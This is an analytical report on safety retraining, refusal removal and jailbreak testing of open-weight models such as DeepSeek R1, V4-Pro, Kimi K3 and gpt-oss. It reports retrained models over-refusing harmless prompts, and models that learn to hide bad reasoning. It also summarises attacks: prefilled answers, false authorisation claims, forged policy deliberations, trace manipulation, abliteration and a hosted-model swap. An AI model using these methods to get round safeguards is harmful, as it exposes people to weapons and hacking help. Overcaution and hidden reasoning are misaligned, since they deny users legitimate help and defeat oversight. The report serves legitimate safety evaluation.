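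The company reports minimal accuracy loss on six standard tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. These are mostly easier than the competition problems R1 became known for, so they could miss a loss in difficult reasoning. The announcement gives example answers but no censorship rate. *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*, by fleahunter, reports that the censorship test used about 25 sensitive questions, with GPT-5 as the judge. Even if R1 Slim answered all 25 freely, it might still censor up to 13% of similar questions.

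Multiverse Computing says R1 Slim's protections against harmful output remain intact, but it gives no figures for that either. Removing hundreds of billions of parameters could easily affect refusals, so the model needs to be tested on harmful requests before and after compression to check the claim.

Multiverse Computing made its next release easier to check by publishing the code and data it uses to measure censorship and safety with *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025). Outsiders could also run these tests on R1 Slim. The company has since decensored two more Chinese models, and *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) again says that they still refuse harmful requests.

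### RealSafe-R1

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained five of the distilled models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They had noticed that R1 often mentions a risk in its reasoning trace and then helps anyway, and concluded that it could recognise danger but had not learned how to respond.

They therefore used R1 as the teacher. They gave it harmful requests and an instruction to refuse whenever its reasoning identified an obvious legal or ethical problem, then kept only responses with a clear refusal. This produced 15,000 examples, 10,000 from direct requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks. Giving R1 detailed safety policies had worked less well, because it sometimes argued that a harmful request belonged in a less restricted category.

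The retraining was one pass through 15,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 117 updates to the weights, whereas DeepSeek made at least 25,000 updates when it created the distilled models. Refusals still rose sharply. The table shows each original model's result first and the retrained model's second. The StrongREJECT columns give harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the XSTest columns give the share of prompts that the model fully refused.

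| Size | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, automated jailbreak | XSTest, unsafe prompts | XSTest, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% |
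| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% |

The refusals of harmless prompts in the last column are a serious problem. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase "slight", but the 7B model went from refusing about one in twelve to refusing almost nine in ten. It refused harmless prompts nearly as often as unsafe ones, which makes it close to useless for any subject that sounds sensitive. The 32B model distinguished between the two much better, though it still refused almost a fifth of the harmless prompts.

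The training data probably caused this. Every example ended in a refusal, so the data included no questions that sound dangerous but should be answered. Adding such questions would be one way to test this explanation.

*STAR-S* (2026), a paper by a different team that proposes a competing training method, found that RealSafe-R1's training raised over-refusal in the 14B model from 12.9% to 21.7%, averaged over two test sets. On XSTest alone, the rate rose from 10.4% to 18.8%, a smaller increase than Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found. The two teams may have used different settings or definitions of a refusal, but both found that the model refused more harmless prompts after retraining.

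The retrained 32B model still fully complied 31.8% of the time, down from 49.8%, on 254 harmful prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT. These prompts are probably less blatant than those in StrongREJECT, on which the same model scored zero.

Reasoning scores held up fairly well. The average over five general tests rose in four of the five models, but one of those tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Without it, the average fell by one or two points in four models and rose by about one in the 14B model. Programming scores fell in all five models, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

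### Two models called DeepSeek-R1-Safe

China Unicom's DeepSeek-R1-Safe came from Zhang and colleagues, who also tested R1 and its distilled models on CHiSafetyBench. They fine-tuned all seven models on about 50,000 examples. Some dealt with risks such as discrimination and infringement of rights, and others were ordinary reasoning examples, meant to keep the models from losing their ability to reason.

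| CHiSafetyBench, average of seven models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 73.6% | 84.4% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.5% | 68.9% |
| Risky questions handled with constructive guidance | 53.0% | 67.7% |
| Harmful responses | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The paper's introduction puts the rise in refusals at 18.39 percentage points, but the team's averages give 8.39. The rate of harmful responses, which matters most, was already low, so this benchmark had little room to show improvement. The team also wrote training data for some of the risk areas the benchmark covers, and the gains might be smaller on a test designed by someone else. The team reported no jailbreak or over-refusal results.

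The full R1 improved most at recognising risky content, with accuracy up by 20.3 points. Its largest gain in any category was 72 points, on inciting separatism. Part of that gain could reflect a change in answer format, because the original R1 sometimes responded to political multiple-choice questions with an official statement instead of picking an option.

Reasoning results were mixed. Scores changed by between -3.1 and +1.1 points on mathematics problems, and by between -1.8 and +5.0 points on difficult science questions. Code scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

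Huawei and Zhejiang University announced the other DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. DeepSeek apparently had no part in it. The project's documentation, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe*, describes supervised training on safe responses followed by reinforcement learning. The team built its Chinese and English examples from Chinese and foreign laws and from "core values", and added reasoning traces that consider safety.

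The only published results are Huawei's own. Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports that the model was nearly 100% successful against common problems, in which Huawei includes politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to crime. The company also said its performance was less than 1% below the original R1's. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) adds that the tests covered 14 kinds of threat.

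The success rate fell to 40% when requests were disguised with invented scenarios, role-play or coded text, so about 60% of disguised requests got past the model's training. Jackson presents the 40% figure as an achievement, "over 40% success against jailbreak attempts". It may be one, since R1 without filters gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test. But the two tests used different prompts, and neither news report gives the original R1's rate on Huawei's test.

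Huawei's overall score of 83% is a poor measure of how the model handles either disguised or undisguised prompts. If the score is a simple average over all the test prompts, about 72% of them must have been undisguised. An even split would have given the same model about 70%. According to Reuters, Huawei said its model outperformed the original R1, Alibaba's Qwen-235B and other models by 8% to 15% on this overall measure.

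Both Chinese teams count compliance with political rules as part of safety, so the same answer about separatism could be a success for MAI-DS-R1 and a failure for either of the two models named DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Microsoft and Huawei both trained R1 to refuse more harmful requests, but they changed its political behaviour in opposite directions.

### Versions with refusals removed

Murphy and colleagues showed in February 2025 that fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. They fine-tuned the distilled Llama 70B model and, through services the developers offered to customers, three closed models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four had refused almost every harmful request before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they refused very few, and all scored above 80% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT.

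A high score doesn't guarantee useful answers. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. The researchers therefore read a sample of answers from the version they reported, and found that they were typically detailed and some included reasoning. They did not fine-tune the full R1 in this study, though its published weights would allow someone else to do so.

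The result for the closed models weakens the argument that only open weights carry this risk. However, Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the models' output would have stopped the attacks they used. The closed models' developers can add such a filter, but DeepSeek can't add one to a downloaded copy.

People also publish abliterated models, whose weights they have edited to remove the tendency to refuse requests. In a recent counter-terrorism test, two open models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Removing refusals can also weaken a model's reasoning, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found when they suppressed refusal in models as they ran. Weaker reasoning might deter someone who wants help with a difficult task, but many harmful requests need little reasoning.

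Murphy and colleagues recommend that developers test their models without safety training and assume that a determined user can access a model's full abilities. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 included no such test.

### Who a repaired version protects

Strengthening a model's refusals and removing them both take little training compared with building the model, but strengthening them is harder to do well. A decensored model only has to comply, while a safety-retrained one has to refuse both open and disguised harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. No safety-retrained version has good published results on all three. RealSafe-R1 did well against jailbreaks but refused too many harmless prompts, Huawei's model did poorly on disguised requests, and Microsoft and China Unicom didn't report results for jailbreaks or over-refusal.

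A safety-retrained model can be useful to a company that wants its chatbot to avoid harmful answers, but it does nothing to stop a person who wants them, because that person can download the original R1 or a decensored copy. The retrained weights are also public, so others could fine-tune the model to remove the new refusals.

Few people seem to have chosen Microsoft's modified version, *MAI-DS-R1*. Hugging Face showed 284 monthly downloads for it in October 2025, compared with 57,030 for R1 1776 in November, although Microsoft's model answered political questions about as freely and refused more harmful requests. Downloads don't count people who use a model through a hosting company. But the *MAI DS R1* page on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts, showed in January 2026 that no provider had offered the model since 12 December 2025.

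Running the Zhejiang and Huawei model takes at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers. RealSafe-R1's smaller models are much easier to run, but they refuse harmless prompts most often.

Microsoft still lists the original DeepSeek-R1 in its catalogue, with a warning that the model is "less aligned than other models" and more likely to produce harmful content. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a default filter screens prompts and answers for MAI-DS-R1, but the downloadable weights don't include the filter.

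## Requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks

In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" on bioweapons questions, because it had no blocks against giving the information. He also said that current models were not "literally dangerous in this way", but might become so later that year or the next.

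Whether a model answers a request for help with a weapon depends on its safety training and any filters around it. If it does answer, whether that helps depends on what the model knows and what the person could have found with a search engine. Testers call the extra help uplift. A model gives no uplift if it always refuses, however expert it is, or if its answers add nothing to a web search.

### What Anthropic disclosed about R1

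Amodei said the test checks whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is not on Google or easy to find in textbooks, which comes close to measuring uplift. But the result he reported, that the model had no blocks, concerns only whether it answered.

Anthropic (2025) identified the model as R1 a month later, in a submission to the White House's science and technology office. It wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. "Most" is weaker than Amodei's "absolutely no blocks", so R1 may have refused a few. Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek's model showed no direct capabilities relevant to national security. It was more worried about its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of bioweapons development.

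Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave more detailed figures in September 2025, in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). He said Anthropic had tested R1-0528 on 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists had rated "concerning". The model refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. If the models were equally likely to refuse, chance would produce gaps that large only about 1% to 3% of the time.

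By the same figures, the Claude models refused about half of the questions. This does not support one committee member's written claim that US models like Claude consistently refuse such requests.

Refusals alone can't rank models by danger, because some models' answers may be more useful than others'. If each model answered every question it did not refuse, R1-0528 answered 20 and the two Claude models answered 11 and 12. Either Claude model would then have given more help in total if its answers were twice as useful as R1-0528's. Clark does not report how accurate or useful the answers were.

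Clark judged that, overall, DeepSeek's R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 on Anthropic's biology tests. It was better than the original at cybersecurity but generally behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and used the results to argue for policies it wanted. The March submission cites R1 as a reason for the government to build up its own testing of AI models, while Clark uses the later results to argue for limiting DeepSeek's access to chips. Neither document includes the test questions, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The finding that R1 seldom refuses is still credible because other testers found the same thing in other areas, including Zhou and colleagues, who tested requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's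 finding that R1 posed little new danger also deserves some weight, since a more alarming result would have strengthened either argument.

Amodei's reassurance applied to the models of early 2025, and weak refusals will matter more if open models become more capable. A researcher who led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI argues in Lawfare that people can no longer count on AI systems being too weak to be dangerous, and asks what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available.

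### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's newer models refuse plain requests much more reliably. In May 2026 FAR.AI asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro directly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused every time. FAR.AI then tried three simple attacks, described in its *Security Stress Test*:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
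|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of special authorisation | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Opening of the model's answer written in advance | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

No attack fell below 98% in any area. The quickest, which FAR.AI had copied from social media, was also the most successful.

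FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so any filter DeepSeek had there failed to stop the attacks. A company hosting the model could block the third attack by not letting customers write the start of an answer, but this would not stop the public jailbreak. Someone running the downloaded weights controls everything in the last column.

FAR.AI found that V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model's answers worse, which would have limited the harm. FAR.AI did not measure how much the model's answers add to what an attacker could find through a web search.

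Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) has more on the model's abilities and covers a version from August 2026. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance but had no say over the findings. The testers checked their logs for refusals during the capability tests, since a refusal can look like an inability to do the task.

In cybersecurity, the August version could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia AI thinks it may make certain tasks easier for people without the relevant knowledge, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It showed considerable knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest model tested. Overall, its dangerous capabilities were below those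 of the best open and closed models.

Concordia AI found that safety had improved substantially since the April version, but jailbreaks adapted to the model still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If Concordia AI measured the losses without guardrails, the guardrails recovered less than half of the loss in the area with the smallest gain.

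These scores can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's success rates because the two groups used different attacks and scoring. But both groups found that V4-Pro became much less safe under attack.

For cyberattacks, the jailbroken model is less useful than the best US models would be without their safeguards. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 32% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, a figure partly estimated from a sample of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%, and its much smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 32%, the same as V4 Pro.

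### GLM-5.2 and the wording of the request

CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from its weights and published its assessment in July 2026. The model resisted public jailbreaks better than V4-Pro did in FAR.AI's test, but it helped with hacking when the user did not mention a malicious purpose.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests, each with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the public jailbreak that worked best on it.

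CAISI also measured how much detail the model gave. For each request, it listed terms that a helpful answer would contain and calculated the percentage that appeared in the response. The best jailbreak tended to lower this percentage. A test that measured only whether the model complied would not have shown this, and could have made some jailbreaks look more dangerous than they were. The measure is imperfect, though, because an answer can contain all the listed terms and still be wrong.

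CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task provides a version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that contains a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, but with only ten of them, the 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from 0% to 28%.

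It is unclear whether the model should have refused. Security teams build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and nothing in the benchmark's task identifies the user as a criminal. But criminals can also leave out their purpose, so a model that refuses only when users admit to bad intentions stops very few attackers other than careless ones.

The biology results were worse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the result shows a willingness to answer but doesn't establish that the answers would help someone cause harm.

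Part of the gap with the US models may come from filters. CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, including any for specific subjects such as biology. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, so the gap doesn't show how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI also describes its results as a lower bound on misuse, since people can remove refusals from open-weight models altogether.

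### A test that changed only the stated purpose

Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, directly measured the effect of stated purpose in a pilot published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had identified. Each model got one attempt at each prompt, with no jailbreak and no follow-up questions.

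The testers wrote each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no particular purpose, and as a researcher's question. The technical content stayed the same. Models complied with 17% of the openly harmful versions and 42% of the research versions, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Real researchers benefit from the higher rate, and refusing everyone would deny them that help. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, so 42% is the better guide to what a dishonest user would get. Follow-up questions or a jailbreak would probably raise that rate.

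Across all prompts, models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of responses warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. An LLM judge that looks for refusal phrases could easily count those responses as safe.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse requests about the most obviously dangerous subjects and paid less attention to the routine work of a terrorist group.

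Two of the 27 models were abliterated copies, which rarely or never refused. If every model received the same number of prompts, excluding these two would raise the full refusal rate only slightly, from 57% to about 61%.

Unlike most tests of open models, the pilot also compared answers with web search results. The testers had an AI agent run equivalent searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded how much the model's answer added. Around a third of all responses gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. Since 43% were not full refusals, about three-quarters of those must have done so.

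Fifteen models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. These counts may overstate the danger, because each model gave about 90 responses on average and one bad answer was enough for it to be counted. The published example of accurate instructions concerns explosives, which are much easier to make than a biological weapon. Graders judged the answers by reading them, so the pilot didn't test whether an untrained person could carry out the instructions.

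The results weaken the argument that a chatbot only repeats what anyone can find online. They don't show that open models in general are the problem, since the open Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was one of the two safest models in the pilot, along with Anthropic's closed Claude. The Chinese company MiniMax's model was close behind.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

For cyberattacks, testers can measure ability more directly by having the model attempt an attack in a closed environment. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI did this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their first results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before Moonshot released the weights.

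One test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must work through the attack on its own, using at most 100 million tokens.

The other test was the full set of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The benchmark's most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, according to the joint report. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top US models averaged 76.2%.

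| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the US models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that a model intended for open release can take over a small, poorly defended network without human help. Its success rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 40%.

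A real network would usually be harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders or security software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route through the network existed. Kimi K3 also started inside the network, so the test did not include breaking in.

The zero in the last row is more reassuring, but with 41 tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%.

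Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The US models ran with their developers' filters switched off so that the testers could measure their full ability. The table therefore compares what the models can do, not what they would do for a member of the public. The filters on the public version of a US model might end an attack early, while Kimi K3 would continue, so Kimi K3 could be more useful to an attacker even though it is the weaker model. The assessment has no results for the US models with filters on, so it can't show whether this is true.

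The two institutes ran only some cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They did not test biology or chemistry, and they could not examine how the model behaves after someone alters its weights.

### Removing the knowledge instead of refusing

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the announcement.

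Keeping a model from learning dangerous skills has an advantage over training it to refuse. Jailbreaking the model or removing refusals from its weights can get it to use what it knows, but neither can give it skills it never learned.

The restrictions had only a modest effect, however. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so its release gave the public a more capable hacking model than before. Much of its remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, since exploiting a program takes many of the same abilities as repairing one. Someone with suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in. OpenAI had tested for this kind of misuse before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks itself.

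Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals were no harder to bypass than V4-Pro's. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of the model, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the testers began its answer for it with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

Attackers can avoid even that small effort by using a copy that no longer refuses. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports that an intruder replaced a hosted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with an abliterated version in November 2026. The original had refused 304 of 313 StrongREJECT requests, while the abliterated version refused 2 and scored no lower on two capability benchmarks.

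Limiting what a model learns may therefore prevent misuse of open-weight models better than refusals do, but the measures Moonshot announced apply only to hacking. FAR.AI's attack on K3.1 Pro also worked on requests about chemical and biological weapons.

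## OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers to at most about 2% of requests that used known jailbreaks. When researchers ran the model as an agent in 2026 and attacked it as a malicious user might, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI also found, before releasing the model, that further training could remove nearly all of its refusals.

### Training and release

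OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that the company had postponed them indefinitely in July over security concerns. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model has 21 billion and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which probably explains why most outside attacks have targeted it.

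OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. OpenAI then used deliberative alignment to teach the models its written safety policy. It also trained them to follow an instruction hierarchy, so that when messages conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages.

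Unlike DeepSeek, which applied its safety reward to R1's reasoning traces, OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's traces, because a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them while still misbehaving. The traces can therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, and the company advises developers not to show them to users unfiltered.

OpenAI published safety results with the gpt-oss weights, whereas DeepSeek had released R1 without any safety results. OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. It lists gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety reasoning models built on gpt-oss, but lists no open-weight model among its releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026.

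### Refusals and jailbreaks in the model card

OpenAI tested both models on two sets of disallowed requests. On the older set, they responded safely at least 94% of the time in every category, but OpenAI considers that set too easy to be informative. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, consists of longer conversations that resemble real use. For the jailbreak test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its refusal tests. A language model graded the responses.

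OpenAI reports the share of responses that were not unsafe. The table shows some of these results converted to unsafe rates, so lower is better. The average weights all 11 categories equally.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, non-violent illicit advice | 30.8% | 34.4% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| Conversations, violent illicit advice | 18.3% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 36.7% |
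| Conversations, average of 11 categories | 11.8% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% | Not given |
| Jailbreaks, violence | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% | Not given |

The closed model o4-mini is a useful comparison because OpenAI trained it with a similar process. OpenAI writes that both gpt-oss models tend to do significantly better than o4-mini on the conversations, which is fair for the larger model. The smaller one leads by only about two points on average and trails o4-mini in four categories, by ten points for violent illicit advice and by less than one point in the other three.

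The models did much worse in realistic conversations than under jailbreaks. One likely reason is that the jailbreaks were already public and contained blunt requests, while a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually in a long conversation. The low jailbreak rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would respond to a patient user without a jailbreak.

The gpt-oss models followed the instruction hierarchy less reliably than o4-mini. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make it say it anyway. The user succeeded 36.1% of the time with gpt-oss-20b and 22.0% with gpt-oss-120b, but only 8.3% with o4-mini. OpenAI says developers may be less able to prevent jailbreaks by adding rules to the system message, and suggests that they fine-tune the models against any jailbreaks they encounter.

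The model card gives no over-refusal results. This gap matters because Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab AI Security Team report that open-source developers have complained that the models are too cautious to be useful.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could by altering its weights. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

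OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with some tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another for hacking.

The biology version went through four tests. The comparison models were OpenAI's closed o3, with its refusals removed, and three open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

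| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

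Removing refusals had its most visible effect in the third test, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. In the two tests on laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned version remained below the expert baselines of 54% and 36.4%. Those tests are closer to the practical difficulties of building a weapon, and its scores suggest it would be a less reliable guide to laboratory work than to work on paper.

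SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also took part in the testing. On its four automated tests, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio found o3 more reliable and thorough.

Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles, but it improved little. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve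 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

The study also offers evidence on limiting what a model learns. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data from several sources when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini. The two models still did about equally well on biology once their refusals were removed. Moonshot later removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also had only a modest effect. Halving the data is a mild measure, though, and stricter filtering might do more.

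### The reviewers and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory troubleshooting and a new test with questions not available online.

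One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down was to let the model generate several attempts and select the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. This is plausible because Wallace and colleagues found that such methods added no more than four percentage points in hacking, but some uncertainty remains about how capable the model could become.

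The reviewers advised on the method. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

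The second conclusion depends on comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that had received no such training. The comparison overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to those rivals, which strengthens OpenAI's case. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming responsible. They recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

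### The red-teaming challenge and other attacks

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a public contest to find new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, with a $500,000 prize fund, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The contest ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. It attracted over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, reported more than 600 teams.

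Several of the recognised entries targeted the reasoning meant to keep the model safe. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant called ndurner, describes a project by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. that added invented deliberations about a made-up policy to the user's prompt. The model accepted them and bypassed its instruction hierarchy. A top-20 entry by Shuo Chen's team also dealt with weaknesses in reasoning-based safeguards. ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports an honourable mention for work on the model's brittle handling of the hierarchy and its inconsistent behaviour when it identifies a possible test.

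The Chicago team saw a related problem in gpt-oss-20b, although Roe and colleagues judged the model exceptionally robust to prompt-only jailbreaks after about 15 hours of attacks. When the model refused, its trace often referred to its "policy", and when it complied, it sometimes made up a new one. The model has to recall OpenAI's policy from training, so it may have no reliable way to distinguish the real policy from a convincing imitation.

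Yamaguchi and colleagues found that once gpt-oss-20b had written a particular reasoning trace, its decision to refuse or comply almost never changed. That consistency is useful if the trace applies the policy correctly, but it also means that anyone who can influence the trace can influence the decision, and a person running the weights can write part of the trace.

*Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) measures the effect of both kinds of attack on gpt-oss-20b. The model resisted standard harmful prompts, but new attacks that did not manipulate the trace raised the jailbreak rate from 3.3% to 44.4%. In a separate experiment, manipulating the trace raised the rate from 28.4% to 55.3%. OpenAI's low jailbreak rates therefore hold for known attacks, but a determined researcher can achieve considerably higher rates with new ones.

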